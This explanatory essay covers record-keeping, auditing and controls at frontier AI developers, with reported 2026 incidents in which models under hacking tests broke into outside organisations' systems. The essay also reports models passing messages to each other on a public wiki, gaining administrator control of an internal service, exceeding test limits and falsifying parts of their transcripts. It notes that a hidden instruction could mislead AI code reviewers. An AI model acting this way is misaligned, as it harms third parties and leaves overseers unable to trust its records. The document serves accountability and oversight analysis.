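Someone, or preferably a machine, has to record each event as it happens. A manager who writes up a decision after an accident already knows which parts look bad. The record should also be complete, including refused requests and failed tests as well as successes. Numbering the entries makes a deleted one noticeable, but it doesn't help if someone switches the logging off. A separate system should therefore record when logging stops and who stopped it.

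The people whose actions a log records must not be able to edit it. This is hardest to arrange for administrators, who often run the logging system too. At an AI developer, the log may also need protection from a model under test that is trying to hide how it found an answer.

The company then has to keep the record and be able to find it. Keeping it rules out self-deleting messages like those at FTX. The legal retention periods of five or ten years don't help much if nobody can search the archive.

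### A log that exposes tampering

A company can make tampering visible by chaining the entries in a log together. The system calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here h(i) is the hash of entry i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value.

Real hashes are long, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 3 times the employee number of whoever copied the weights, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 50. Employee 14 makes the first copy, so the first hash is 92, the last two digits of 7 × 50 + 3 × 14 = 392. Employee 27 makes the second copy and later edits the log to blame employee 14.

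| Entry | Who really made the copy | Original hash | Who made it, according to the edited log | Hash calculated from the edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee 14 | 92 | Employee 14 | 92 |
| 2 | Employee 27 | 25 | Employee 14 | 86 |
| 3 | Employee 31 | 68 | Employee 31 | 95 |

If employee 27 changes only the staff number, the second entry no longer matches its hash of 25. If employee 27 replaces that hash with 86, the third entry no longer matches its hash of 68, which depended on the 25. Employee 27 could also recalculate every later hash, and the log would then look consistent and end in 95. To expose this, someone employee 27 doesn't control must already have a copy of the original final hash, 68.

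For example, the company could send its latest hash to internal audit or an outside firm every hour. The only entries an intruder could then change undetected would be those made since the last delivery. The recipient wouldn't need to see the log, and a real hash reveals almost nothing about the records behind it. Someone could quickly find a false record that matches a two-digit hash, but good hash functions have so many possible values that finding a match is practically impossible.

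A chained log can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the system logged every event. If an administrator copies the weights by a route the system doesn't log, the chain stays intact.

### The incidents of 2026

Starting in July 2026, several developers disclosed that models being tested had reached other organisations' systems. These incidents were an unplanned test of the developers' records.

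Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed first, when its own monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, and the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The staff could tell that an AI system was responsible but not which model it used.

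The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its network. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials in files the models had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's technical report sets out this sequence. The two companies made the connection by comparing their records, as a bookkeeper checks a ledger against a bank statement.

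OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

| | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models at three organisations |
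|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 11–13 July | The earliest in April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Anthropic, on 23–24 July |
| Developer linked them to its models | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 27 July, though it had still not reached one of them by 30 July |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Longest time before the developer knew | 9 days | About three months |

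On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had got into four accounts on other services during the same incident. In a separate statement, it disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests run by outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

Outsiders made some of the later discoveries. In June, moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages on which OpenAI's agents had left each other messages. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki that appeared to come from OpenAI, and that outside researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut them down. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. According to SiliconANGLE, the company regarded it as more of the misbehaviour already described in its research, and said that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. Researchers then found traces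 of the agents on other sites, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had read public information on two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen nonpublic information or changed anything. The same day, Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Transluce had found data about the agents on the open web and passed it to OpenAI. It could not clearly attribute some of the other activity it found to any company, but a developer should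 be able to identify its own agents' activity from its logs.

### Records that nobody read

Most of the delay at both companies happened because people didn't read the records or didn't pass on what they had learned. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, so its transcripts were evidently detailed and easy to search. It could have found the earliest incidents in May. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the security company that supplied the test environment could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

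OpenAI had several warnings but dealt with each one separately, as Société Générale had with the queries about Kerviel's trades. In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led on-call staff to a hacking test in which models were leaving messages on an internal service. The staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the service crashed, responders found on 5 July that the models had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and preserved its storage, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the messages or see what they meant.

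OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and raise an alarm, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the models had done when it improved the monitors.

It is harder to judge whether the records were complete, because an incident that left no trace in the logs would not appear in either company's timeline. OpenAI's continuing discoveries could mean its review is thorough or that it has trouble searching its own logs. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, complained on 2 September that the company still hadn't said how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation. He had also asked about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier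 tests.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the models had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI, however, reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but they are a good reason to keep a second log that a model under test can't access.

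OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the break-in by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. With a complete list of copies of the weights, OpenAI should have found that version at once.

These incidents are weaker evidence about records of what people do. Developers have their own reasons to keep test transcripts, since researchers study them, but less reason to record who overruled whom. OpenAI's technical report includes the on-call staff's advice on 27 June but not their reasons for it. The incidents also don't show whether either company could reconstruct what happened if an employee copied the weights, because nobody is known to have tried.

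### The costs of keeping records

**Privacy.** A detailed access log shows what employees do all day, and customers' conversations with a model can be far more sensitive. But to find out who copied the weights, an investigator needs only the account, time, file, destination and amount of data. A company can also store personal details separately and put only a hash of them in the chained log, so that it can later delete the details without breaking the chain.

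**Legal exposure.** A frank note about a danger may end up in court. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena about the July intrusion that defines "OpenAI" to include the company's employees, board members and affiliates. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to put less in writing, and staff would then raise objections by phone, leaving no record. But a company without records can't prove that it took a warning seriously, and American courts can penalise a company that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit. A sensible compromise is to set deletion dates in advance and suspend deletion as soon as an incident occurs.

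**Theft.** Some records are worth stealing. A thief could use a list of every copy of the weights to find one, and transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks and other people's passwords. Hugging Face analysed its attack log with a model on its own machines, partly because commercial models refused to process the attack commands. This also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. Developers can reduce the risk by removing passwords before storing a log and by applying least privilege to the log.

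These problems are much worse for some records than for others. Transcripts of every test and conversation are bulky and full of confidential information. A log of researchers' requests to copy model weights, at 50 requests a week, would grow by only 2,600 entries a year. It would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet and contain no customer data, so a developer would have little excuse for not keeping it.

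## How can outsiders tell whether the controls work?

A complete log of every copy of the weights can reassure only the people who can read it. Investors, regulators and the public have to rely on someone else's report that a developer's controls work. That report is more credible if whoever makes it has tested the controls and won't lose money by disclosing a problem. American law has provided for such checks on financial controls since 2002, and some proposals for AI copy parts of that system.

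### Three checks on financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. At a listed company, it makes three groups answer for the controls over financial reporting:

1. The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, it isn't misleading, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious flaws in the controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.
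2. Management assesses the controls every year and publishes the result. If it finds a material weakness, it has to say so and can't call the controls effective.
3. At larger companies, an outside auditor also tests the controls and publishes an opinion on them. This is called attestation.

The Act also created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, who had previously policed themselves.

Suppose the second approver of large payments signs without reading. The chief executive can certify the accounts in good faith, because nobody has mentioned the problem. Management may also miss it in its own assessment if staff check only that each payment has two signatures. An auditor who asks the approver to explain a few payments is more likely to notice.

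Certification is probably the weakest of these checks, because executives can claim they didn't know about a problem. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty.

### Are the checks worth their cost?

Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley costs large companies more in total but is a greater burden for small ones, according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* calls this finding obvious because earlier studies had found the same thing. In 2006, for example, GAO reported that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley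 Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* gives these figures, along with a RAND finding that the costs had led more small companies to leave the stock market.

The benefits are harder to measure because nobody can count the frauds that the Act prevented. Whitehouse (2017) describes a study suggesting that exempting smaller companies from an audit of their controls left investors no better off, despite the savings. Still, auditors gave clean opinions to a few companies that the SEC later accused of fraud.

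Cost is a poor argument for exempting a frontier developer, whether or not it justifies exempting small companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At the old rate of 13 cents per $100 of revenue, its audit fees for the quarter would have been about $22 million.

The SEC may exempt such companies anyway. In May 2026 it proposed limiting attestation to a smaller group of companies, in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). A company would join this group only once outsiders held at least $2 billion of its shares, up from $700 million. It would also have to have been registered for at least 60 months, up from 12, as Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* explains.

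The longer wait is the change that matters for AI developers, because it applies to companies of any size. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, calculates that it would reduce the number of companies that need attestation by about 1,600, or 58%. The exempted companies would include GE Vernova, an energy company with 75,000 employees, whose auditor already gives an opinion on its controls. The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public, but Georgiev considers the evidence for this mixed at best.

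### What Anthropic and SpaceX have to show

Both companies joined the stock market in 2026, and the checks apply to them in stages:

| Check | First due | If the SEC adopts its proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by executives | With the first regular report | No change |
| Management's assessment | Early 2028, for the year 2027 | No change |
| Auditor's attestation | Early 2028, for the year 2027 | Probably early 2032, for the year 2031 |

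Alphabet and Meta have gone through all three checks for years. None of the checks applies to OpenAI while it is private, and none applied to FTX.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, says the company's financial controls don't yet meet all the standards that will eventually apply. The company had found deficiencies, and because it had not fully documented its controls or tested them as the Act requires, it could not rule out a material weakness. It had bought xAI only in February 2026 and had not finished giving that business the controls a larger company needs. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the share sale, partly because of what she called "troubling gaps" in the company's books (Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*).

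These admissions are less alarming than they sound. A company about to sell shares has good reason to list everything that could go wrong, because investors may sue over a risk it left out. "We can't rule out a material weakness" mostly means SpaceX hadn't done the tests. The deficiencies it had already found are more informative, but the prospectus doesn't describe them.

Anthropic was in a similar legal position before its share sale, because the Act did not require private companies to make this assessment. In its prospectus, Anthropic identified itself as a "non-accelerated filer", a category exempt from attestation. Under the current rules, it will leave that category at the end of 2027.

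### Why a clean opinion may not cover the weights

The auditor tests controls over a company's financial reporting. Under the PCAOB's standard, these include controls that prevent or quickly detect unauthorised use of the company's assets, but only where such use could materially affect the financial statements.

Copying a model may have no such effect. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and records the full amount as a research expense, so its balance sheet gives the weights no value. If an employee copies the weights, the developer still has them, its bank balance is unchanged, and its accounts remain correct. Sales may fall later because a competitor is using the copy, but the developer can report that fall accurately. An auditor could therefore give the financial controls a clean opinion without asking who can copy the weights.

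Decisions about releasing a model have even less to do with a company's financial accounts, because a chief executive can overrule the safety team without making any figure in them wrong.

The financial audit may help indirectly. Auditors usually test who can change the accounting software and whether the company removes the access of people who leave. They also look at whether the audit committee does its job. A company that learns to control access to its ledger may find it easier to control access to its model weights, but better financial controls won't necessarily lead to better controls elsewhere.

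SpaceX's prospectus, for example, lists model weights among the assets that hackers or insiders might compromise, and warns that the company's cybersecurity controls may not work. That warning is separate from the passage on financial controls, and the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether it is justified. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's filing has little about risks to people other than investors, and wants a second prospectus covering those risks. A second prospectus would be useful, but it would still be the company's own description of itself unless someone checked it.

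### Internal audit

The standard way to organise checks inside a company is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main association, promotes. Applied to the rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights, it would work roughly like this:

- The first line is the people who do the work. Infrastructure engineers run the approval system and follow the rule.
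- The second line is specialists who support and challenge them. A security risk team decides whether two approvers are enough and watches for exceptions.
- The third line is internal audit. It tests whether the engineers and the risk team are both doing what they say, and reports to the board.

The security team can't be its own third line, because it would be checking a rule it had helped to design.

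Gomez and colleagues examine four choices that a frontier AI developer has to make about internal audit. One is what to cover. They compare the three layers of controls that they identify:

| Layer | Example of what internal audit would test | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether filters reliably block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
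| System | Whether access controls and logs work in live operation | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether anyone can override a decision to hold back a release | Slowly | Low | Low |

Basic controls belong mostly to the system and governance layers, so testing them should cost less and cause less disruption than the rest of the assessment. Existing audit skills also transfer well. Someone who has tested access to a bank's payment system already knows most of the questions to ask about access to stored model weights.

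The developer also has to decide who does the auditing. Its own employees are less likely to leak secrets, but they may be reluctant to criticise colleagues and bosses. An outside firm is more independent, but it has to see the same secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

Developers release major models about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss about three releases between visits. More frequent or continuous audits would keep up better but take more of the staff's time. It might make sense to check board oversight once a year and compare copies of the weights with approvals every week, because the comparison is easy to automate.

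The last choice is what internal auditors may look at. Policies and organisation charts are safe to hand over but show only that a control exists on paper. Interviews, incident records and logs are better evidence of whether it operates. Auditors could view the most sensitive technical material only in a secure room or for a limited time. They rarely need a copy of the weights to test the controls on access to them, and shouldn't be given one.

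Alphabet and Meta have internal audit departments, as nearly all large listed companies do, but it is unclear whether these examine access to model weights or decisions about releases. It is also unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has an internal audit unit that does so. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, which Anthropic and SpaceX chose, does not. The New York exchange has proposed giving newly listed companies up to five years to set up the function, and the Institute of Internal Auditors objects (Cohn 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). The institute's members would benefit from a stricter rule, but the objection has merit, because a company that releases three models a year could release 15 in that time.

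Internal audit reports go to the board, so the public learns nothing from them unless the company publishes them or an outside auditor reads them. Gomez and colleagues also cite a warning that internal auditors struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. At SpaceX, for example, an internal auditor would report to a board whose members Elon Musk can replace.

### Four levels of assurance

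Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders with access to confidential information regularly audit frontier developers. The audits would cover misuse of models, unintended behaviour, the security of weights and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models. The board would get the full report, and the public would get an edited version.

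Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so the proposal sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can rely on | What the auditor can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly what the company provides | Something about the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | Something about risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
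| 3 | Evidence on all relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions | More certain findings about the whole company, though a determined deception might still succeed | No |
| 4 | Enough evidence to check even what the company might falsify | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | No |

The two-person rule shows how the levels might differ in practice. At level 1, the developer gives the auditor its policy and demonstrates that the software refuses to make a copy without a second approval. The auditor can say that the control worked in the demonstration. At level 2, the auditor interviews engineers and compares the access logs with the approvals. The auditor can then say whether people followed the rule, according to those logs. At level 3, the auditor might collect the logs directly from the machines and look for routes that avoid the approval software.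 At level 4, the auditor would also need to know that the developer had shown it every machine, which nobody can reliably establish yet.

An auditor at level 2 can find out a great deal with the right method. Financial auditors often test a sample. If 5% of payments lack a proper approval, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if a developer makes 2,600 copies of its weights in a year and one of them is a theft, a sample of 60 has only about a 2% chance of including it. Sampling can show whether staff are careless, but reliably finding a single theft requires comparing every copy with its approval, which a computer can do in seconds.

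An audit can also go out of date soon after it ends, because developers keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, a finding about access to a model's weights would lapse when the developer moved them to a new data centre.

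Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. The argument doesn't depend on their neutrality, since a developer's account of its own security is hardly more neutral. Some developers may accept closer scrutiny. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to let evaluators work inside the company even if its competitors don't do the same.

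### How auditors fail

The auditing firm Arthur Andersen shows what can go wrong when an auditor depends on its client. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing the accounts and $27 million for other services, including consulting. It had also done some of Enron's internal audit work, so it was partly checking its own work. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at the firm, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

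The Sarbanes–Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. The company still pays the auditor, but the Act gave the job of hiring the auditor to the board's audit committee, so that a chief financial officer can't easily dismiss an auditor for being critical.

Dependence could be worse in AI because there are few frontier developers. An audit firm with six clients that offends one of them may lose a sixth of its income. Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access. Developers now decide, contract by contract, what evaluators may see, and they can influence when an assessment takes place and whether it is published. An evaluator that takes no fee but publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model.

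Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. The least finished part of the proposal is how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the developer. One option would be a levy on all frontier developers, paid to a body that assigns the auditors.

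An audit can fail if it relies on weak evidence. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. It had said that a trustee was holding the money in Asian bank accounts. For several years its auditor, EY, relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of it. KPMG, another accounting firm, investigated and couldn't verify the balances. Two Philippine banks, where the money was later supposed to be, then said that the documents were false.

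An auditor can check a company's ledger against a bank statement only if the statement comes directly from the bank. If the company supplies both, the auditor is just comparing the company's claims with each other.

At an AI developer, the equivalent mistake would be to accept a manager's spreadsheet as the list of copies of the weights. Access at level 2 or above addresses this, particularly if auditors collect records directly from the systems. Auditors could also ask cloud companies which machines the developer rents and how much data has left them. But a cloud company can't see copies on the developer's own hardware, so even a good audit of the weights will rest on weaker evidence than a good audit of a bank balance.

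**Box-checking.** Andersen also audited WorldCom. WorldCom refused to give Andersen access to its main ledger, and Andersen accepted this without telling the audit committee. According to the investigation by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, Andersen relied heavily on comparing new figures with old ones, and did little further work when it found no unexpected changes. Comparing figures this way is a real audit procedure, and Andersen carried it out. But the purpose of the fraud was to keep WorldCom's figures from changing while the industry around it was in crisis, so the lack of change should have worried the auditors.

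An auditor of weight security could make the same mistake by recording that access reviews take place without asking what the reviews changed. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and widen the audit when something looks odd, instead of only confirming the measures the developer picked. They also want an accreditation system and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to punish careless work.

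This would help, but it would not be enough. Germany already had a public regulator of auditors while EY was approving Wirecard's accounts. The regulator fined EY and banned it from taking on certain new clients for two years, but only in 2023, almost three years after Wirecard collapsed.

### RAND's four models

An audit needs a standard to test against and some consequence if the company fails. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew up four models for AI:

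| Model | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a law passed by Congress | Government inspectors and testers who try to break in, with incident reports and protected whistleblowers | A plan to fix the problem, rising penalties, public disclosure, and suspension of operations |
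| Authorisation for federal use | The federal government, through its purchasing rules | An outside assessor, with regular scans for flaws | A plan to fix the problem, then loss of permission to supply the government |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium of developers and other interested groups | An outside assessor, then a committee | A plan to fix the problem, public disclosure, then loss of the certificate |
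| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, perhaps with help from shared standards | Nobody has to, though government testers could try to break in if a developer wants them to | No formal penalty |

RAND's researchers rate government enforcement highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the most burdensome approach. They rate self-regulation lowest for security and compliance, but consider its burden light. These ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, not measurements. The researchers also point out that developers might cooperate more sincerely with an industry scheme because they would have helped to write it. By contrast, a developer that disliked strict federal purchasing rules could stop selling to the government.

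The White House accord is closest to self-regulation, although it adds an external auditor. SB 53 doesn't fit any of the models neatly, because it lets the government penalise developers but mostly leaves them to set their own standards.

Only the first model protects whistleblowers. This is a serious omission from the others, because employee tips expose more fraud than auditors do. The first model is also the only one that requires developers to let government testers try to break in, which can show that a control fails even when all its documentation is in order. An industry scheme could easily add both.

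Much of the burden in the government model comes from its aim of keeping out foreign states. A narrower law could require every frontier developer to meet only a basic standard, such as two approvers for each copy, complete logs and prompt removal of access for people who leave. Inspectors would test whether developers meet it. This would cost far less, and developers would have trouble arguing that they need more time to work out how to comply. The law would also need penalties that a regulator is willing to use. Government agencies and many businesses rely on these models every day, so a regulator might hesitate to suspend a developer's operations over a missing approval, but it would have little reason to hesitate over a fine.

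## Which dangers would basic controls leave in place?

A developer could have short access lists, complete logs and an attentive board, and still release a dangerous model. Fraud is deliberate and has well-known remedies, such as requiring a second approver. A second approver makes theft harder but is less useful against an honest mistake, because the second person may make it too. Suppose a developer's best researchers wrongly believe that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. The approvers will probably believe them, and the board will receive a report that accurately describes the researchers' mistaken view.

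Basic controls also do too little against state attackers, but honest misjudgment is the best argument for detailed technical rules. These rules cover what to test a model for, how to test it and what to do about the results.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The same software contributed to both crashes:

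1. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.
2. MCAS took its readings from only one of the plane's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air.
3. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have.
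4. If the pilots corrected this and the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. It did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates accidents, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing checked the rating by moving the tail in a flight simulator as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once.

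The FAA's own guidance allowed the assumption about quick reactions, and Boeing used it for all its models. As early as 2002, a study by the FAA and the industry had found that methods for predicting such human errors were unsatisfactory.

Boeing had plenty of approvals and documents. The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* found that the company and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included regulators from nine authorities besides the FAA, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that rules are less likely to cover every situation as aircraft become more complex, so a plane can comply with all of them and still be unsafe.

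This makes the MAX an awkward example for supporters of technical rules. Aviation already had many such rules, and one of them gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane on an order of 200. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Better technical rules might still have prevented the crashes. A requirement to simulate the faulty sensor with all its warnings would have tested the mistaken assumption, and the NTSB recommended something similar.

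### Basic controls also failed at Boeing

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how Boeing made its decisions. Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but it relies heavily on Boeing's internal documents and on interviews.

**Independent approval.** The FAA lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. One such employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016, after a test flight, one raised concerns about faulty readings. Colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the FAA never heard about them.

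**An approver may lack important information.** In March 2016 the project's chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He later told investigators he hadn't known that the system used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on engineers who didn't report to him.

Boeing did not update some of its certification documents as MCAS changed. Hours after Teal approved a change to MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

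**Board oversight.** According to JD Supra, the court in the shareholder suit over the Boeing crashes found that the allegations, if true, exposed most of the board to a substantial likelihood of liability. The directors later settled the suit.

The most important evidence was a simulator test from November 2012, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds, so the result would have given the FAA good reason to question the design. Boeing wasn't required to share it with the FAA, and the House investigators found no evidence that it did.

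Good basic controls would probably have brought that test result to the right people. But if the pilot had happened to respond in three seconds, there would have been no alarming result to pass on, and a completely independent approver who followed the FAA's guidance could have accepted the "major" rating in good faith. Only a better test would then have caught the mistake.

### Which decisions need technical standards?

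The same problem could arise at several points before the release of an AI model:

| Decision | How an honest developer could get it wrong |
|---|---|
| Which dangerous capabilities to test for | It tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but not whether several agents together can break into a power company |
| How hard to try to bring out a capability | It tests the model without the tools that a criminal would give it |
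| What result counts as dangerous | It chooses a pass mark that has no known connection to real harm |
| How well the safeguards must work | It tests them against simple tricks, but not against someone who keeps trying for a month |
| What result stops a release or further training | It agrees no limit in advance, so a borderline result looks acceptable when the launch is a week away |

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to make these decisions. A developer would first set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It would then pair each threshold for a model's test score with a threshold for its safeguards. If the model reached the first before its safeguards reached the second, development would stop until they did.

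In an invented example, the tolerance is a 1% chance per year that someone uses the model to damage critical infrastructure. Experts estimate that a model scoring above 60% on a set of hacking tasks would create a 20% chance per year if it had no safeguards. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, they must stop at least 95%:

20% × (1 − 0.95) = 1%

If testing shows that they stop only 90%, the remaining risk is 2%, and the developer has to wait. It can keep the delay short by doing most of the preparation before it trains the model.

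None of the basic controls could supply the numbers in this calculation. They could ensure that the right people approved the 95% threshold and that nobody changed it later. But if the experts should have said 40% rather than 20%, safeguards that stop 95% of attacks would leave twice the permitted risk, even though the threshold had been properly approved.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. But a strict limit can fail, as it did with the MAX. Boeing had rated the malfunction "major", so it had to meet only the requirements for that rating. An AI developer could similarly meet a strict limit because it had honestly misjudged what its model can do.

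This is a serious problem for numerical limits on AI, because the estimates are much less certain than those in aviation. Experts can guess how much a hacking score matters, but they have few real attacks to compare it with. A law that fixed the 60% threshold might soon look arbitrary. A safer law would require developers to set such thresholds before testing, explain them to an outside expert, and test the model with the tools attackers would have. A regulator could then tighten the details as the evidence improves. These rules would probably draw fewer staff away from basic controls than general paperwork does, because the people who test models are mostly not the people who guard the weights.

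### When AI agents write and review code

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has already handed much of its staff's work to AI. Claude writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about Anthropic's prospectus. The figure doesn't show who reviews that code, which could be a person checking every important change or another copy of Claude.

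Suppose one copy of a model writes a change to the software that controls access to the weights, and a second copy, with its own account, reviews and approves it. This formally satisfies segregation of duties, but the protection depends on the second party being able to refuse, and two copies of a model are much less independent than two people. A training fault that makes one copy behave badly is present in every copy, and an instruction hidden in a file could mislead both copies.

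The same problem affects ordinary errors. Suppose the code contains 1,000 faults and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of the 100 faults that the first missed, so both miss only ten. If they miss the same faults, the second review catches none of the remaining 100.

| Share of the first reviewer's missed faults that the second also misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
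|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 10 |
| 50% (partly shared blind spots) | 50 |
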